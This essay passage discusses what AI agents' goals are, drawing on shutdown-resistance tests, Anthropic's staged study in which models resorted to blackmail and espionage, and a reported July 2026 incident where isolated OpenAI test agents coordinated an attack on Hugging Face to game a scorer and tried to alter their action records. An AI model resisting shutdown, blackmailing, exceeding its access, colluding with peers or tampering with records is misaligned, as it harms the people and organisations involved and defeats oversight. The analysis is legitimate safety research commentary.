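Resistance in the middle column fits all three motives. If a model resists only while it has questions left, that is good evidence of instrumental reasoning, because it avoids shutdown only when this helps with something else. But finishing the questions may also be a means to a further goal, such as pleasing the user or getting a good score. Even a model that complied in every version might have done so because it recognised the test and wanted people to trust it. Behaviour can rule out some terminal goals, but many others would usually have led to the same choices.

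### Blackmail and espionage in staged scenarios

In its 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", Anthropic gave models from several developers freedom to act and put obstacles in the way of their goals. According to a passage from the study reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer tested were at least sometimes willing to act against the organisation they worked for, including through blackmail, corporate espionage and, in the most extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic compared the models to a trusted employee who suddenly begins to work against the company, and attributed their actions to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion.

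The usual reply is that the scenarios were contrived. In the blackmail experiments, for example, the researchers set up both an imminent action and a way for the model to prevent it. A language model has learned from many stories in which a character finds a secret and uses it, so it might have continued the story in the most natural way. Anthropic also reported at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

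This is a good reason not to treat the results as estimates of how often models would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, since a model acting out a story with access to someone's real email can do real harm. The experiments show that models could connect a harmful action to a goal it would serve. They provide little evidence about terminal goals, because a model may pursue a goal only while its instructions or the scenario call for it.

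### What the agents wanted in the Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 provides evidence from a situation that was not staged to provoke this behaviour. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their motives. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

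Because of a mistake in the test, many of the agents had received impossible tasks. They soon worked out which answers to submit, but believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such check. METR found that the attack seemed motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the scorer worked, and much less by a wish to steal answers.

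The agents' behaviour matches much of what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. They gained access to other people's computers, recruited helpers, gathered information and looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, all to get a passing score. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied were interested in altering their records. In the cases METR saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the scorer and did not mention fooling people. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

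The agents tried to get a passing score without doing the task, but this does not show that they wanted reward for its own sake. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer involves a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward, and an agent with an impossible task never had the second option. It might have preferred to solve the task honestly, or it might have learned in training to keep trying until it passes a test. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

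Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give the group useful information. METR attributes part of the agents' willingness to join the attack to a general tendency to help their "peers". The agent-neutral goal "that agents like me pass" would give an agent a reason to take such risks for others, but the agent-relative goal "that I pass" would not. The evidence for the agent-neutral goal is limited, though, because recruiters looked for agents with little to lose. Some were nearly out of resources, and others believed the scorer would reject them anyway.

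One of the main organisers assigned agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the software in its own task. When they found none, it seemed to stop pursuing the attack. An agent would behave this way if access were only a means to another goal. But the record of this agent ends shortly afterwards, so it may have run out of time.
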